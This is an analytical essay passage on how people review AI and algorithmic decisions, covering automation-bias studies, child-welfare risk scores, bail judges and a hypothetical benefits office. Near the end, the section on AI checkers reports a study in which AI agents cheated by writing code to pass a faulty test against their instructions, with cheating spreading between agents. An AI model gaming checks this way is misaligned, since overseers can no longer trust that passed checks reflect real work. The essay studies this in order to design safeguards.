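Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, compared clinicians working alone with clinicians who saw an AI's predictions. They asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for real, anonymised patients with severe breathing trouble, which can have several causes at once. When the AI was wrong about a cause, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong prediction. Clinicians who saw it gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

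These experiments provide little evidence about *f*, the share of good decisions that reviewers spoil. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gives a rough idea of both rates. Physicians trusted 24% of the wrong outputs from an AI that used tools and showed its reasoning, and distrusted 5% of its correct ones. If the benefits office's clerks did equally well, they would fix 152 mistakes and spoil about 450 correct decisions, leaving the office with nearly 500 errors. That comparison is unfair to the physicians, who had good reason to be suspicious because roughly two thirds of the outputs they saw were wrong. If the software were right 98% of the time, they might distrust fewer of its correct outputs, but they would probably also miss more of its mistakes.

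*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake, and the pathologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases.

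Other groups fall between these extremes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. Because results vary this much, the benefits office has to measure what share of errors its own clerks catch rather than take the figure from other research.

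### Staff who resisted a faulty score

In 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, to help them decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault then fed the model wrong information, such as zeros where a family had a history with the county, so some of the scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced.

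Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually right. After investigating, the county provided services in more than half of the underscored cases and in 15% of the others.

Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The system flagged the reports it scored as riskiest for investigation. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged because of the fault. They overrode the other 43% of the mistaken flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

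The hotline staff did better than many of the doctors partly because they had independent information. They had heard the telephone call, which the model had not used, and could look up the family's records themselves, while Jabbour's clinicians had much the same X-rays and test results as the AI. The hotline staff had also learned the job before the score existed, and they were deciding about real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias.

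The kind of error may also matter. A faulty database query produces a score that clashes with what the caller has just said, whereas the planted errors in the Pakistani trial came in fluent medical prose. Lack of time seems a weaker explanation for that trial's results, since the physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, but it could still matter in a busy office. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. The number of cases was small.

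De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an unplanned fault, so they could not vary these conditions one at a time. They also counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the model was meant to produce, which may itself have been wrong for some families.

A reviewer's access to independent information is the easiest of these conditions for an institution to change. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) argues that a person must notice an error before she can judge it, and that omissions are especially hard to notice. If the office's software gives the clerk a summary that includes the cleaner's monthly income but omits the dates of her two paydays, nothing in the summary looks wrong. The paper favours an interface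 that keeps the whole original document and makes the important words stand out. The clerk would see the payslips with the dates in darker type, and could still read the parts the AI had not highlighted.

### Are people and AI better together?

People and AI together usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two would have done better alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found this in 2024 from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The same is true in the imaginary office, where the clerks alone make 300 mistakes a month, the software alone makes 200, and the two together make 218.

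In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis, restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It draws on 420 papers and measures differences in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, so 0.5 means that the average result moved by half the usual spread between participants. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the 2024 analysis. But they scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone, compared with 0.23 below in 2024, so newer AI has not removed this shortfall.

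The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 include a test of the AI alone. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, which Vaccaro and colleagues say needs testing in controlled experiments, but it is encouraging for an office that would rather have clerks deal with unusual pay patterns than re-check the software's addition.

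The experiments may also understate what reviewers could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten studies gave any participants that feedback. When people had explanations from the AI but no feedback, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes no benefit. No study randomly assigned who got feedback, so the difference could have another cause.

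If this association is causal, it would be a problem for the benefits office, because its clerks rarely find out which of the refusals they approved were wrong.

### How better AI can make review worse

Suppose a proper check takes three minutes. If 2% of decisions are wrong, even a clerk who never misses anything finds only one mistake per 50 files, or one every two and a half hours. If the software improves until 0.2% are wrong, she finds one every 25 hours, and she would probably read less carefully.

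When software improves, the clerks who check it can pay so much less attention that more mistakes get through than before. Suppose the software makes 300 mistakes and the clerks catch 60%, which leaves 120. Better software makes only 200, but the clerks relax and catch 20%, which leaves 160. They would have to catch at least 40% to keep the number of missed mistakes from rising.

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues have analysed this problem in a theoretical model, which Stanford describes in an article for general readers. In the model, people put in more effort when they have the power to decide. An organisation may therefore do better to leave a decision with a person even if the AI would decide better, and in some cases improving the AI harms the organisation because staff stop trying. When an imperfect AI is in charge and people are expected to correct it, the results are best if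 it makes bad decisions often enough to keep them alert. The model also includes "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations staff dislike so much that they do the work needed to argue against them.

None of this is data, and the lung pathology trial is some evidence against it, since the AI there was rarely wrong and few pathologists were misled by following it. But a trial is shorter than a career, and its participants know they are being watched. Rubber-stamping can also produce fewer errors than sincere review if the software is good and the reviewers are mediocre. Clerks who approve everything miss all 200 mistakes but spoil no correct decisions, so the office ends up with 200 errors instead of 218. The office would then be paying for a safeguard that did nothing, and nobody would be checking when the software went badly wrong.

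Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that an institution can miss such a decline if it only compares staff who use AI with staff who don't. Suppose staff with AI score 90 and staff without it score 80. A few years later the scores are 85 and 70. The benefit of AI appears to have grown from 10 points to 15, although the institution's results have got worse.

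### Making reviewers more effective

One remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. The clerk works out the claimant's income before the screen shows her the software's figure, and she looks again if the two differ. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI either as a first opinion or as a second opinion, after their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but neither did clearly better than the AI alone. So judging first doesn't guarantee a better result, and the clerk still does all the work she did before. It also can't help the cleaner if the clerk and the software both add up her payslips.

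The software could instead withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with an idealised system that hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message leaving the decision to the clinician. Treatment accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. Clinicians working alone had reached 62%, though the difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. Unnecessary treatments returned to their usual level, but clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, against 31% when working alone. Some may have taken a withheld prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it didn't mean that. The effect was weaker among clinicians who had used such tools before, so practice may help. In the benefits office, "no recommendation" might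 likewise lead clerks to assume that something was wrong with the claim.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers give reasons in their own words and that the software make them stop and think before important actions. Heydari cites experiments from 2021 in which interfaces that forced people to think more deliberately reduced overreliance but took more effort. For the office, "On which dates was she paid?" would be a more useful question than "Why do you agree?", because the clerk can answer the first only by opening the payslips but could answer the second by pasting in the software's reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations written by the AI do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

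*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which 175 students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples with AI help. Warnings reduced how far they took on the AI's bias. However, a general warning doesn't identify which cases a reviewer should doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of more specific help with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six AI recommendations in the trial contained serious planted errors. One group saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing three other AI models' confidence in the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The group received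 both nudges together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

The office can test whichever remedy it picks with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refusals a month and clerks catch 20. The estimated catch rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. After four months and 200 seeded errors, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%. Someone has to withdraw the planted refusals before any letters go out. The seeds should also resemble the software's real mistakes, which the office can learn from its random audits. If it plants claims with a missing signature, clerks may catch nearly all of them and still miss every double payday.

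Seeded errors also give clerks something to find, and telling them afterwards which ones they missed supplies the feedback that most experiments left out. Seeded errors don't show how many correct decisions the clerks wrongly change. An experienced officer can check this by re-examining the overrides, of which there are only 178 a month in the opening example, 80 good and 98 bad. If she does so before the letters go out, she can also prevent some of the harm. If she let through 72 of the good overrides and a quarter of the bad ones, the office would have about 153 errors, compared with 200 if there were no review at all. But clerks may come to see the second look as a reprimand and stop overriding.

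The office can also give reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. Checking all 10,000 claims at ninety seconds each takes 250 hours, which is enough time to spend five minutes on each of the 3,000 refusals. All 200 of the software's mistakes are among those refusals. Even if the extra time made clerks no more accurate, they would fix 80 mistakes and wrongly overturn 28 of the 2,800 correct refusals (1%), leaving 148 errors. This works only because the example ignores claims granted by mistake. A real office would also need to check a random sample of granted claims.

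Breast screening provides good evidence that reviewers can get more done in the same time. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Heydari describes, AI helped radiologists spot cancers and helped decide whether one or two of them would read each mammogram, where the usual practice was two. In the first analysis, the AI-supported group had 44.3% less reading work and a similar rate of cancer detection. A 2026 follow-up found that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common by the trial's preset standard. The trial tested the whole screening process on real patients, which few of the other studies did.

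### AI as a checker

Since human attention is scarce, an institution might ask a second AI to check the first, or two AIs to check each other. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If each of two checkers misses a share *p* of mistakes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). Out of 200 wrong refusals, that would be 11 missed instead of 2. With perfect correlation, the second checker would add nothing and 20 would get through.

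Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs, which suggests that buying the two best models is a poor way to get independent opinions.

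The 60% describes how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the *ρ* in the formula describes how often they go wrong together. The 60% still matters for checking, because when two wrong answers differ, the office can see that there is a problem. If the only options are "pay" and "refuse", two wrong checkers always agree. The office should therefore ask each model for the claimant's average income and how it calculated it, so that some shared failures show up as different numbers.

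Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the marker, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched its own. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit their automated analysis. The audit agreed well with the analysis, but they warn that both might contain the same errors.

The traffic-light trial shows that AI checkers can help people. Physicians who saw the combined rating of three checking models from different families did better. But the researchers had planted the errors by hand, so the checkers were not especially likely to make the same ones. They might do worse on mistakes that a language model makes by itself. An office that tests an AI checker only with planted errors could therefore overestimate it.

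Letting AI agents discuss a case does not reliably catch errors. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, cites Gu and colleagues' study of 3,600 medical cases, in which groups of agents sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. In 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the data, the group suppressed a correct minority opinion.

Seck proposes judging a system partly by its "silent errors", wrong decisions that take effect without any signal that a person should look. His system divides a decision into steps, such as gathering evidence, checking it against the rules and challenging the conclusion, and determines whether a person must approve the result. Seck compared it with two standard ways of getting a language model to work through a problem, using 11 appeals against refusals of medical treatment. His system was right in 91% of cases, and the others in 55% and 45%. More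 importantly for an institution, it made no silent errors, while the others made five or six each.

This is a tiny test by the system's own inventor, and the abstract's figure of 91% implies one wrong case out of 11, although the abstract describes two. A count of silent errors can also mislead by itself, because a system that sent all 11 appeals to a person would have none. Institutions would also need to know how many correct decisions were sent for review, for the same reason that they need to know both *c* and *f*. The measure is still a good one. If the benefits office's software refuses 200 people wrongly but marks 150 of those refusals as doubtful, its clerks can spend their five minutes on the marked cases.

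AI checkers may also be influenced by who makes a claim. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave AI agents false findings about medical images after the agents had stated their own opinions. How readily they gave way depended on the finding's supposed source. An agent reviewing refusals might similarly defer too readily to a decision labelled "senior officer", so the office could remove such labels before the agent sees the file.

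Some work can't be checked against a known right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Models that excel at long technical tasks did no better than chance here, so an institution can't assume that a model that does technical work well will also judge well. The verdicts are only expert opinions, and the experts often disagreed at first. When they discussed proposals in pairs after scoring them alone, agreement rose from 53% to 68% among the judgements they felt strongly about. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person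 had misread a proposal, which a conversation soon corrects.

Finally, agents can learn to satisfy a check without doing the work. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anything their teammates had done. The experiments traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

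Cheating then spread between agents. Of those that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. If the office's agents had access to one another's files and to the automatic check's rule, which passes any refusal with a regulation number and an income figure, they might learn to supply both even when the figure was wrong. It would be safer to keep the checker's tests out of the agents' instructions, to stop the agents seeing which shortcuts had worked for others, and to have clerks open the payslips in a random sample of the refusals that the checker had passed.

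## Whether local discretion adds knowledge or noise

Anyone who opens the cleaner's file can see the two payslip dates, but other overrides rest on things that no file contains. Suppose the benefits office also makes hardship payments, and software recommends how many weeks of payment each claimant should get. The right number depends partly on recorded facts, such as rent and savings, and partly on context that the software doesn't have, such as a sister who has offered to help. A clerk who interviews the claimant learns something about that context, but she may misjudge it.

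### When an override should help

The right number of weeks is *f* + *u*, where *f* is the software's figure and *u* is the effect of the unseen context. Suppose *u* averages zero and has a variance of 4, so context typically moves the right answer by about two weeks in either direction. If the office always follows the software, its average squared error is 4.

The clerk's reading of the context is *u* + *e*, where *e* is her own error. Suppose *e* also averages zero but has a variance of 9. If she adds her whole reading to the software's figure, she removes *u* from the error and puts *e* in its place, so the average squared error rises from 4 to 9. She could instead give her reading a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *e* is independent of *u*, the average squared error is then

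(1 − *w*)² × 4 + *w*² × 9.

This is lowest, at about 2.8, when *w* is 4/13. If the interview suggests six and a half extra weeks, she should add two. She improves on the software at any weight below 8/13 and does worse than it at any weight above that. Discretion can therefore help and still be overused. If staff do harm with their overrides, their institution may be wrong to conclude that they know nothing useful.

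For a yes-or-no decision, the weight becomes a threshold. Suppose claimants qualify for extra help if they need more than a certain number of weeks, and the software's estimate for one claimant is a week below that. The clerk should override only if her own reading is more than 3.25 weeks above the software's estimate, because 4/13 of 3.25 is one. If she trusted her reading completely, she would override whenever it was more than one week above. With errors that follow a bell curve, she would then override 39% of such cases instead of the 18% she should.

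If the clerk also overestimates every claimant's need by three weeks, her best weight falls to 2/11 and the lowest possible error rises to 3.3. The software's error variance of 4 is an average. It might be 1 for tenants with steady wages and 16 for people who have just left a violent partner, which would make the clerk's best weights 1/10 and 16/25. So she has to know where the software is less accurate as well as what the claimant needs. In Gans's model of generative AI, people learn this only slowly when the tasks are varied.

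### Managers and judges who overrode the score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the rating. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and passed over an applicant with a better rating. Their data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. Half of the workers in these jobs left within 99 days, so the firms cared a good deal about retention.

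Workers stayed substantially longer at places that had adopted the test. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the firms that also recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions had brought in more productive workers.

The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green-rated applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. They also compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer. The comparison suggests that many managers gave their own impressions too much weight, but it doesn't show that the best number of exceptions is zero.

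*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city who saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

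A judge may override a recommendation only because she is more lenient than the people who designed it. Angelova and colleagues controlled for this by asking how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same proportion as each judge did. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

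On average, misconduct among the defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm and one in ten did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide their overrides.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lay in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. They jailed more low-risk defendants in the days after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

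By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was possible to tell who was right. But a hardship payment has several aims, and an office that measured only one might mistake a clerk's attention to the others for poor judgement.

People also follow recommendations for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, perhaps because a judge who follows one has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain.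 They returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A low override rate in the benefits office might likewise mean either that the clerks agree with the software or that they follow it to avoid blame.

### Discretion in child welfare

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County often noticed faulty risk scores, and the hotline is also the best-known case of discretion narrowing a racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every report scoring 15 or more out of 20. The county then supplied better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran the comparison. The table gives the corrected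 figures for reports on which staff had a choice.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Staff investigated fewer children than they would have by following the score alone, which partly explains why the gap was smaller. But the ratio between the two groups also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16. The new data also reversed the result on accuracy. The score alone was more accurate than staff using it in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

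A narrower gap would be a bad result if it left children in danger, so the reasons for the overrides matter. Staff told Cheng and colleagues that the score gave too little weight to the allegation itself and rated families higher for having used public services. One child had the maximum score of 20, but the caseworker saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody. Staff also thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. They wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge, but the tool estimated whether a child would enter foster care or be the subject of another report within two years.

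The score may have improved the staff's decisions too. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using data from 2010 to 2020. The gap between Black and White children in investigations fell by 3.3 points from 11, and the gap in removals from home fell by about 1.7 points, nearly half. By the paper's measure, needless investigations and missed cases both became rarer for both groups. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. The corrected figures in the table also show a narrower gap after its introduction, but the fall is only 0.7 points, over a shorter period.

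Rittenhouse and colleagues mention that call screeners never learned what happened to families after making their recommendations, so they had no good way to find out how much weight their own impressions deserved. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This may be sensible, because when the score leaves a decision close, even a modest piece of context should be able to change it.

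### From the front desk to the designers

When clerks lose discretion, it moves elsewhere in the institution. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this shift in the Dutch student grants office. Officials there once knew most of their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

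The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, at first using computers to store information and print decisions. Each further step required standard categories, so officials had less and less to decide. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still deal with the public but fill in fixed electronic forms. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides nearly every case, and the people who design it make the important choices.

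An official who disliked students with cars could affect only the students she dealt with, but a designer who counts a car as wealth affects all of them. Over the twentieth century, governments also placed controls on officials, such as legal review, a superior's signature and appeals to a court, but most of these apply to one decision at a time. A student can appeal against her own grant but may never learn that someone chose the definition of income that reduced it.

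ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool, treats such design choices as policy decisions. For example, when a report involved several children, the first version of the tool showed staff only the highest score among them, so a family with five children had five chances of a high score. There may be good reasons for this, since one child in danger is enough to justify a visit, but it is a policy about large families, and a supervisor looking at a single score would not see it. Whoever writes the instructions for an office's language model has the same power to set policy, since a single sentence such as "treat unexplained deposits as income" could change thousands of decisions.

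### What a language model can't read

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026), an essay by a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, divides Scott's *metis*, or practical knowledge, into two kinds. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, which software can gradually absorb. Constitutive metis "is destroyed by the act of formalization itself". Li's example is an oncologist planning treatment with a patient and her family. The doctor has to work out whether the patient's daughter wants aggressive treatment because her mother does or because of her own grief. Li thinks that such knowledge comes into being during the conversation, so nobody can extract it and use it elsewhere, and that better models won't change this.

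People had written down much of what older systems missed, but in a form that the software couldn't use. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares a risk assessment adopted by more than 30 American states with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in, and finds that the scores did not reflect what they had written about the families. A language model can read the notes, the allegation and ten years of case history. Suppose this cut the variance of the unseen context in hardship claims from 4 to 1. The best weight to give the clerk's reading would fall to 1/10, and using it would reduce the average squared error only from 1 to 0.9.

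A model that uses the clerk's notes also creates a new risk, because its errors are no longer independent of hers. Suppose the model gives her interview note the ideal weight of 4/13. She thinks the recommendation misses what she heard in the interview, so she gives her own reading another 4/13. Her reading now has a total weight of 8/13, and the average squared error is back at 4, as if nobody had interviewed the claimant. The office should therefore tell clerks what information the model has used.

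Models will lack some context because nobody records it. A model can also conduct an interview, which weakens Li's argument about knowledge that arises in conversation, though claimants may tell a person things they wouldn't tell a machine. Li has a better argument about cases in which people agree on the facts but not on what they mean. For example, they may disagree about whether a claimant who gave her savings to a sick brother made herself poor on purpose. More text won't settle this, and until someone with authority does, there is no right number of weeks from which to measure an error. This is a reason for an accountable person to decide what the rule means, but not for every clerk to decide it separately.

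Li presents no new data. Li calls this category of tasks permanent, but also says that individual tasks leave it, as simple tax preparation largely has. If a task leaves the category whenever software masters it, no result could count against the claim that the category is permanent. It is easier to test Li's practical advice that, for these tasks, a person should decide with AI's help instead of reviewing a finished recommendation.

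Few field studies have checked how people's overrides of a language model turned out, as the bail study did for a risk score. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) is a small study of how people adapt a model's output. Between January and August 2025, 30 entrepreneurs used a business-planning tool called BizChat, most of them through workshops at a community workspace in Pittsburgh. In interviews, ten of them described how people helped one another fit generic text to their real customers and tell accurate statements from merely plausible ones. Some worried that an instant plan let them skip the thinking that planning is meant to prompt.

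The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the edits improved the plans. The edits probably helped in many cases, because an owner knows her customers much better than a clerk knows a claimant after one interview. If the variance of the clerk's error were 1 instead of 9, her best weight would be 4/5, and the average squared error would fall from 4 to 0.8.

### Designing for exceptions

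An exception route is a defined way of sending an unusual case to someone who may depart from the rule. In Allegheny County, the highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override this. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court officers could recommend a departure from the algorithm if their supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Clerks might use an exception route in the same way, mainly to refuse people the software would have paid. So the benefits office could let a clerk overrule the software alone to pay a claim, but require a second signature to overrule it to refuse one.

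When clerks record the reason for each override, their managers can use what the clerks know to improve the rule. Suppose the claims software refuses all 60 workers with two paydays in the month, and clerks override 20 of these refusals. If each clerk notes "paid on the 1st and 29th, so I averaged", the head of claims will find 20 entries with the same cause in the override log. She can then change the calculation, which also helps the other 40 workers and means clerks no longer need to make the exception.

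A reason that clerks often give for overriding the software may not be a good one. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and a log of their overrides might have made the address look important. Before changing a rule, the office should fully re-examine random samples of both overrides and similar cases in which the clerk followed the software. Retraining the software on every override would build in the clerks' mistakes along with their knowledge.

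The office might also give more freedom to clerks whose past overrides turned out well. Seniority may not be a good substitute for such a record, since the better bail judges had about as many years of experience as the others. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior staff at a child-abuse hotline followed the score less closely than newer staff, but this does not show that they used their freedom better.

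Track records are hard to measure. If 50 clerks decided their overrides by tossing a coin, and auditors checked 20 overrides per clerk, about one clerk would get 15 or more right by luck. Missing outcomes make measurement harder. Without the random assignment of cases, the bail data would have been consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. The benefits office would need to assign claims to clerks at random and audit each clerk's overrides for many months before it could tell who deserved more freedom. Angelova and colleagues suggest that it may also be possible to teach weaker judges what the best ones look for, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but did not test this.

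### Equal treatment and fit to the case

Even well-used discretion makes a payment depend partly on who conducts the interview. At the best weight of 4/13, about 1.9 of the average squared error of 2.8 comes from context that the clerk still leaves out, and about 0.9 comes from her misreadings. Two claimants with identical needs who saw different clerks would typically get payments about 1.3 weeks apart. This difference is noise, and the software alone would have paid them the same. But the software would also pay the same to any two claimants with matching records, even though their needs would typically differ by nearly three weeks.

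For the cleaner, equal treatment and fit do not conflict, because the law already bases her claim on her average earnings. Every worker paid every four weeks should get the same correct calculation, whichever clerk she sees. A hardship payment depends on circumstances that no rule lists in full, so there is more reason to accept some variation between clerks. The office should still check how that variation affects different groups. The average error can look acceptable even when clerks give women a week too little and men a week too much, much as the Dutch officials did with the girls who could sew.

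The office could also limit how much one person's judgement can change a payment. A clerk might add or subtract up to two weeks on her own and need a colleague's agreement for anything more. Staff at the Allegheny hotline did something like this informally, by talking across their cubicles about reports they were unsure of.

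## Whether people keep the skills to take the work back

A clerk can overrule the benefits office's software, or do its work when it breaks down, only if she still knows how to decide a claim. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can take that knowledge away. Engineers at industrial plants automated whatever they could, then left the operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who had spent years watching could become a novice again. If he took over, he might push the plant too far one way and then the other, unable to tell whether a strange reading came from the fault or from his own clumsiness. He would also be taking over during a fault, when the plant needed an unusually skilled operator.

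Understanding fades as well. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they build it up by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Automated plants could rely for a while on operators who had once controlled them by hand, but later operators would lack that experience.

Suppose the benefits office's software decides the ordinary claims and passes the doubtful ones to clerks. Clerks who have decided thousands of ordinary claims know what a normal month's pay looks like, so they notice a second payday in the same month. A clerk hired next year will get only the doubtful claims, so she won't learn from deciding ordinary ones as her colleagues did.

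The office can lose skill because experts forget, because beginners never learn, or because it no longer has the people who know why it works as it does. The evidence differs for each.

### Experts who get out of practice

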